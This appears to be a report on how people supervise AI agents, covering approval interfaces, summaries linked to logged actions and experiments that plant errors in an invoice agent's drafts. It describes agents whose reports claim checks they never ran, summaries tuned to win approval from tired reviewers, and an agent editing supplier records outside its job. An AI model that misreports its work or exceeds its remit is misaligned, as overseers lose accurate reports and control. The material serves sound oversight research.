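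Eight participants described switching between the two panels and often missing actions while doing so, and some supervisors relied on the plan alone. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had acted. One assumed that the agent had bought a product because it was the cheapest. These participants had a record of the agent's actions but still lacked information they wanted, which is the best argument in these studies for showing supervisors the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

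An agent should give supervisors reasons they can check. "I chose the best value" is less useful than "cheapest of 12 results, sorted by price" with a link to the list. Tang and colleagues recommend that a request for confirmation show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which warning signs it flagged or overlooked. They suggest putting this information on the web page itself so that supervisors don't have to divide their attention. Their experiment didn't test that design, and participants couldn't question the agent because they were watching recordings. None of the four studies directly compares asking an agent with reading its log.

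### The memory and attention that approval demands

The trouble with the two panels fits a broader argument by Mitchell and colleagues in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They think that approving an agent's actions demands more memory and attention than current interfaces support, and that the work gradually makes people worse at it. The argument has five steps:

1. The person using an agent often has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.
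2. To judge each request for approval, they need to remember the agent's goal, its plan, what it has done and what state it is in, and to foresee what could go wrong. The relevant information is spread across several places and may change or disappear.
3. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgements, and they find it hard to switch to careful analysis in the middle of a routine task.
4. As they do less of the underlying work, they lose the skill and awareness they need when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.
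5. If developers use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, they may reward confident summaries that tired people approve without much thought.

The developer interviews and the website experiment support the second and third steps. So does a study of four software engineers, cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, in which engagement fell as a task went on. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the fifth step could happen, but don't show that it has happened to any particular agent. If it did, an agent's summaries would become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and supervisors would have even more reason to consult the log.

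By this argument, a record could reduce the supervisor's load. Suppose the invoice agent asks to draft a payment to a supplier whose bank details it changed forty actions earlier. In a chat, the supervisor has to remember the change or scroll back to find it. An approval screen can instead display "bank details changed today at 10:14" beside the amount.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes at once, so the supervisor can judge related actions together. That suits drafts and other reversible work, but the supervisor would see a payment only after it had gone out. They also propose that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. A supervisor who estimated September's packaging costs before opening the report might notice a wrong total, though a €900 error in €42,200 is small enough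 to miss with a rough estimate.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But people rarely study every detail, explanations can be wrong, and a good interface doesn't help someone who has been approving requests for too long or doesn't know the work. Companies also need to provide breaks, rotate the task and give supervisors regular practice at doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike some of these measures, because early evidence suggests that users prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much.

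### Summaries that link to logged actions

An interface can combine a summary with a log by linking each claim in the summary to the action that supports it. *HANSEL*, which presents interactive evidence for checking web agents after a run, explains that when the source pages and the trace are separate from the summary, users have to find the relevant information and work out how it relates to the agent's actions themselves.

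For the packaging report, a linked summary could look like this:

| Sentence in the summary | Logged action | What the interface displays |
|---|---|---|
| "I've gone through all fourteen invoices" | 14 files read at 09:02 | 14 of 14 files read |
| "I checked the totals" | None | No calculation found |
| "It's ready to send" | Report saved at 09:04 | Saved, required check missing |

The supervisor can read this almost as quickly as the original message, and the missing calculation now has its own row. The design works with either a first-person or an impersonal summary, because "I checked the totals" and "Totals checked" would need the same evidence.

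A link can still lead to the wrong evidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes invented numbers from real numbers reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. If the packaging report linked its September total to a real calculation of August's invoices, a supervisor who saw only that the link worked would be wrongly reassured. The interface should therefore show next to the link what the calculation covered, such as "14 of 14 September invoices".

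The word "verified" needs similar detail. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends stating who or what did the checking, on what evidence, and how separate the checker was from the agent. "Sum recalculated by the accounting system from 14 invoices" meets most of that standard, while "Verified" from a second copy of the same model does not. Software that looks for false claims in reports can help, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found that its detector missed some false claims and raised false alarms about other claims. The paper recommends using such checks to support review, not replace it.

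Other designs make the log itself easier to use. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's run as a visual trace with errors in red. Users can also fork a run and redirect it from there. In a user study, one participant had an agent compare two designs for a chat application. He saw three red errors in one branch and worked out that the agent had finished its research but failed to turn the results into a web page. The fix was to give the agent permission to save its files. Red marks work well for failures that other software reports, such as a command that won't run, but they wouldn't flag a wrong total in a report that saved successfully.

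Tests of these interfaces are small and measure different things. In a study of *AgentGUI*, eight people answered questions about agent runs in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds using a standard dashboard. People could find information faster, but finding a fact in response to a question is easier than noticing an error nobody has mentioned.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) comes closer to the supervisor's task. In one study, 12 people tried three summaries of an agent's trace: a flowchart, a summary with citations and a specification summary. The researchers then used what they had learned to design a new interface and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster. The difference was fairly large (0.65 standard deviations), but the estimate is imprecise with so few participants. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the interface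 improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

Linked summaries call for caution because a page full of working links may look thoroughly checked. Designers can reduce this risk by making unsupported claims at least as prominent as supported ones. In the packaging report, "No calculation found" should appear at the top, and the approve button could stay inactive until someone has done the calculation.

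## Testing whether a design improves oversight

Few of the designs discussed so far have been tested directly to see whether supervisors catch more errors with them. A company can run such a test with its own agent and staff, and some recent guidance encourages this, but there is no standard method yet.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the supervisor about automation bias. Or researchers can give supervisors an AI system to monitor and count how often they detect bad output and override it correctly. The checklist takes little work, but a company could pass it with supervisors who catch nothing. The experiment measures how well supervisors perform, but it requires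 people trained in research methods, and the result may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt.

Regulators mostly offer checklists, some of which include tests. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns against assuming that human operators will inevitably detect anomalies (EDPS, 2025). According to the law firm DLA Piper, the supervisor's later checklist asks for escalation procedures, logs and performance indicators (EDPS, 2026). *Human review*, from the British regulator, the ICO, goes a little further. It recommends testing the review process on a sample of decisions, and suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

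### Planting errors in the invoice agent's drafts

Suppose the company wants to know whether calling its agent "Alex" instead of "Invoice matching" changes how many wrong payments its supervisors stop. It needs drafts for which it already knows the right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and then introducing one known change. The company could take 40 drafts that someone has checked against the orders and put one error into each of eight:

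| Planted error | Number | Money at risk in each | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount differs from the order | 3 | €240 | Purchase order |
| Duplicate of a paid invoice | 3 | €1,100 | Payment history |
| Supplier's bank details changed | 2 | €4,800 | Supplier record |

A supervisor who catches everything except the changed bank details has 75% recall but protects only 30% of the money (€4,020 of €13,620). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so the company should report both recall and the share of money protected.

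Some planted errors turn out to be unfair or trivial. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in the designs of machine-learning experiments, checks for this by showing reviewers the original and altered designs side by side and asking them to choose the sounder one. The reviewers then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is valid, ambiguous or invalid. A senior clerk who isn't taking part could do the same for the invoices. Someone should also recheck any supposedly correct draft that several supervisors flag, because it may contain a real error that the company missed.

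*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that tests with planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error planted. Good results on duplicates and wrong amounts are therefore weak evidence that people would catch a kind of fraud that nobody thought to include.

The errors should also be planted early enough to go through any automated screening before they reach human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the invoice supervisors normally see only drafts marked "unsure", a test that hands them all eight errors will make the company's oversight look better than it is.

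### Changing one cue at a time

The company runs the agent once, saves the output and shows the same drafts to every supervisor. If the agent answered live, one supervisor might receive a clearer explanation than another, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the name. Supervisors can't question saved output, so the company needs a separate test to find out whether they would learn more by questioning the agent.

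A computer then randomly assigns supervisors to the two versions, preferably within groups of similar experience, so that one version doesn't get most of the senior clerks. Everything except the name should stay the same, including the role description, how long the agent is said to have been in use, the layout and the facts in each message. The ALEX-3 experiment changed several of these together, so nobody can tell which change affected the managers.

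The company could test a second cue without doubling the number of supervisors. It could create four versions by pairing each name with a portrait and with a document icon. Half the supervisors would see each name and half would see each picture, so everyone would contribute to both comparisons. This works well for measuring the separate effects of the name and the picture, but finding out whether the portrait matters more when the agent is called Alex would take many more people.

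The instructions can also affect the results, because supervisors who are told that the drafts contain errors will probably search harder than they normally do. *Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing a neutral instruction with an explicit request to audit the work. If supervisors catch the changed bank details only when asked to look for errors, they have the skill to find such errors but don't normally use it, and more training probably won't help much.

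The time limit and workload in a test should resemble those of the job. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and an interface that works well without such a target may fail when people have to meet one.

### What to record

For each supervisor, the company should record:

- the share of planted errors caught, by kind and severity;
- the share of correct drafts wrongly flagged;
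- the time spent on each draft;
- which drafts the supervisor escalated, and what they decided about the others;
- which documents they opened before deciding;
- whether and when they stopped the agent.

The record of which documents a supervisor opened helps explain why they missed an error. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the relevant information was available, whether the supervisor noticed it and whether they interpreted it correctly. A supervisor who approved a wrong amount without opening the order needs a different interface from one who opened the order and misread it.

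Supervisors who flag nothing must stay in the results. In the manager experiment, 100 of the 813 managers submitted no reviewed documents, and Wiles and colleagues left them out of the analysis of review quality. Their scoring rule also treats F1 as missing for anyone who made no flags. Precision is indeed undefined for a person who flags nothing, but their recall is zero. If a friendly name led more people to approve everything, a company that dropped them would lose the very effect it was looking for. (The share of managers who submitted nothing didn't differ detectably between the groups in this case.)

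The company needs a second exercise to test whether supervisors would stop a running agent. Reviewing finished drafts doesn't test this, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. In one simulated run, the agent could begin editing supplier records, which isn't part of its job. In another, it could do something unusual but permitted, such as reading an old order twice. A good interface leads supervisors to stop the first run and let the second continue.

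*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. A new interface can shorten the review, but it won't help much if the delay comes from waiting for someone with permission to suspend the agent.

Trust questionnaires are less important than all this, and they come last in the session because questions about trust might make people more suspicious of the drafts that follow. They are still worth including because a company will want to know if its staff dislike an interface, and the answers can reveal a mismatch between how people feel about it and how well they catch errors.

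### Scoring escalation

Escalation is harder to score than detection because the right decision depends on how well the manager has done. A manager who has missed six of eight errors is right to ask for a second review, while one who has missed none wastes a colleague's time by asking. Wiles and colleagues therefore counted how often managers' decisions matched their performance, using 50% recall as the cutoff.

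A single percentage of matching decisions can mislead, as this invented comparison of 100 supervisors per design shows:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught less than half of the errors | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, asked for a second review | 36 (60%) | 65 (72%) |
| Caught at least half of the errors | 40 | 10 |
| Of these, asked for a second review | 8 (20%) | 7 (70%) |
| Decisions that matched performance | 68 | 68 |

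Both designs get the same score, but with design A, supervisors who had missed a lot were three times as likely to ask for help as those who had not. With design B, both groups asked at almost the same rate, and most requests were justified only because almost everyone had done badly. The company should report the escalation rate for each group separately. The gap between the two rates (40 points for A, 2 for B) is a better measure than the score of whether people know when they need help.

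The 50% line is also arbitrary, since a supervisor who misses only one of eight errors may have missed the €4,800 one. It is better to have second reviewers actually do the reviews. If they catch 41% of the remaining errors, as managers in the ALEX-3 experiment's tool group did, a second review finds two or three errors when the supervisor missed six. When the supervisor missed only one, the same amount of work finds it less than half the time.

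When supervisors can escalate individual drafts, an escalated error shouldn't count as caught until the second reviewer catches it. Otherwise a design that led supervisors to escalate every draft would get the best possible score.

### Whether supervisors noticed the cue

If the name makes no difference, the company needs to know whether supervisors noticed it. Researchers often check this by asking people how humanlike the agent seemed, but the periscope experiment shows that this check can fail. Carter and colleagues used the Godspeed questionnaire, which has five scales such as "machinelike" to "humanlike" and "artificial" to "lifelike". The ratings distinguished the robot avatar from the camera eye only when the same people rated both. The avatar then scored 16.1 and the camera eye 9.94. These appear to be totals over the five scales, which would make the averages about 3.2 and 2.0 per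 scale.

Carter and colleagues think that people who see only one picture have nothing to compare it with. This is plausible, but the same questionnaire detected differences between the voices even though each participant heard only one voice. A supervisor at work also sees only one version of the agent, so ratings from people who saw both versions show that the difference is visible, but they don't show that it affected anyone in the experiment.

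At the end of the test, the company could also ask supervisors what the agent was called, what its picture showed and who had produced the drafts, to check whether they noticed how it was presented. In the manager experiment, 76% of the AI tool group correctly identified who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of the AI employee group. If a label lowers recall by 0.07 among people who notice it, and a quarter of people don't, the average fall is only about 0.05.

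Wiles and colleagues were right to keep the managers who answered the question about the label incorrectly. People who notice labels may also read documents more carefully, so excluding those who don't could leave two groups that differ in more than the label.

### How many supervisors the test needs

The number depends on how much supervisors differ from one another and on the smallest effect the company wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

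n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of supervisors in each group, σ is the standard deviation of recall between supervisors and δ is the difference in recall to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that a real difference of size δ would produce a significant result four times out of five.

The manager experiment gives a rough value for σ. Wiles and colleagues analysed recall for about 238 managers per group and report a standard error of 0.020 for the difference between groups, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 or 0.22. With σ = 0.21 and δ = 0.07, the formula gives 142 supervisors per group, or 284 in all. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many supervisors.

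Some participants will drop out or fail the attention check, so a study has to recruit more people than it needs. In the registration of the manager experiment, Bedard assumed that 75% of participants would return for the main task and that 75% of those would pass the attention check, which leaves 56%. At that rate, the company would need to recruit about 250 people per group to end up with 142.

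Few accounts departments have 500 supervisors, but there are ways to manage with fewer:

- Each supervisor can work with both versions, on different drafts and in random order. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 71 supervisors are enough in total. However, people who see both names may guess the purpose of the test, and habits from the first version can carry over to the second.
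- Each supervisor can review more planted errors. With eight errors, luck alone gives someone who catches 41% on average a standard deviation of about 0.17. With 20 errors it is 0.11. If the overall standard deviation was 0.21 with eight errors, this would reduce the requirement from 142 to about 84 per group, but the session would be longer or the errors more frequent.
- Several companies that use the same agent can run the same test and combine the results.

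Testing a few people on many cases gives precise results for those people only. In one example, Gan and Gan calculate that using 100 wrong and 100 correct cases gives a standard error of about 0.25 for d′, and that raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. A company with six supervisors could use such a test to learn whether those six need help, but it would learn little about how other supervisors would respond to the agent's name.

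### Small groups and exaggerated effects

Each group included roughly 62 managers whose companies had agents on their organisational charts. With groups of that size, the smallest difference in recall the test can detect with 80% power is about 0.11. If the true fall is 0.07, the test finds a significant result less than half the time.

Significant results from such a test also tend to be too large. At this size, a difference has to reach about 0.074 to count as significant, so a test that correctly estimated the true fall of 0.07 would report no significant effect. Only overestimates pass. The table shows what this does on average, counting only significant results in the right direction:

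| True fall in recall | Supervisors per group | Chance of a significant result | Average fall in significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 142 | 80% | 0.08 |
| 0.07 | 62 | 46% | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 62 | 12% | 0.09 |

A small test that happens to succeed would show a fall of 0.09 or 0.10 whether the true fall was 0.03 or 0.07. Readers who see only the successful tests can't tell which true value produced them. The fall of about 0.07 in the manager experiment comes from a subgroup of this size, so anyone repeating the experiment should plan for a smaller effect.

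An average can hide a real effect in one part of the staff, but most studies have too few people to analyze each part separately. Bedard's registered plan was for about 260 managers per group, enough to detect an average fall of about 0.05, but the field for the smallest detectable effect is blank in the public entry.

Testing whether an effect differs between two kinds of supervisor takes far more people than testing whether there is an effect at all. Suppose 23% of supervisors work in companies with agents on their charts, and the company sponsoring the test wants to detect a 0.07 difference between the label's effect on them and its effect on everyone else. The company needs about 800 people per group, or about 570 if it recruits equal numbers of both kinds. If it cares only about its own staff, it can skip comparing the two kinds and recruit 142 of its staff per group. Either way, it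 should write down the subgroup and the main outcome before anyone sees the results.

### From a short session to months of work

Even a large, careful experiment can differ from real oversight work in important ways. The undergraduates in the periscope experiment took part for course credit, in sessions of about 33 minutes. They got immediate feedback, and their adviser was wrong half the time. An accounts clerk, by contrast, knows the suppliers, works with the same agent for months and may never find out that a payment was wrong.

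Students are good enough for an early test of whether people can tell two tones of voice apart, but they are a poor substitute for real supervisors when the effect depends on workplace habits or on who expects to be held responsible for a mistake. The managers in the ALEX-3 experiment were much closer to real supervisors, but they had only 20 minutes, and most had presumably never worked with ALEX-3 or anything like it.

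A short session can miss effects that fade or grow over time. Supervisors may stop noticing a portrait after a week, or they may check carefully at first, then less as the agent keeps getting things right. They may also lose skill. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterwards. A half-hour experiment couldn't have shown this fall, though changes in effort or in the patients could explain some of it.

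The invoice test above has errors in 20% of its drafts, ten times the rate of an agent that is right 98% of the time, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking for errors than they would in real work. To test clerks when errors are rare, the company can follow the laboratory test by planting errors in the live queue, perhaps one a day for a clerk who reviews a hundred drafts. Each clerk would see 60 over twelve weeks. The payment system must block these drafts even if a clerk approves them, and staff should know that such tests happen, but not which drafts are involved.

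For the live test, Gan and Gan recommend introducing a new tool to teams in random order, so that every team eventually gets it and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. They would also control for calendar time, since the effect of a busy December could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Colleagues in one team tend to work alike, so twenty people in two teams provide less evidence than twenty people in twenty teams.

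Nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. The introduction of a new model seems a particularly good time to retest, because the model may make different kinds of errors, and the planted errors should change to match.

### What to conclude from the results

Before the test, the company should decide how large a loss in detection it would accept for a design that staff prefer. Without such a limit, it can't judge whether a finding of "no significant difference" rules out an unacceptable loss. If 142 supervisors per group show the same average recall, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to +0.05. A company that can't accept a loss of more than 0.03 would need about 380 per group to rule one out, even with identical averages.

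A rise in recall alone also doesn't show that detection has improved, since supervisors may just be flagging more drafts. In the table, better detection means that recall rises and d′ doesn't fall.

| Trust | Detection | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The design reassures people while they miss more errors. Reject it for oversight, even if staff prefer it. | Find out which documents supervisors stopped opening |
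| Rises | Rises | The design is probably better, because of the detection result. The higher trust is a bonus. | Check time and false alarms, then test it in live work for several weeks |
| No clear change | No clear change | If the confidence interval rules out the largest acceptable loss, choose by cost or preference. If it doesn't, the test hasn't settled the matter. | Check that supervisors noticed the cue, then test more people or keep the existing design |
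| Falls | Rises | The design makes people warier and helps them catch errors. It is a good candidate for oversight. | Check whether they also reject more correct drafts, and whether they keep using it |
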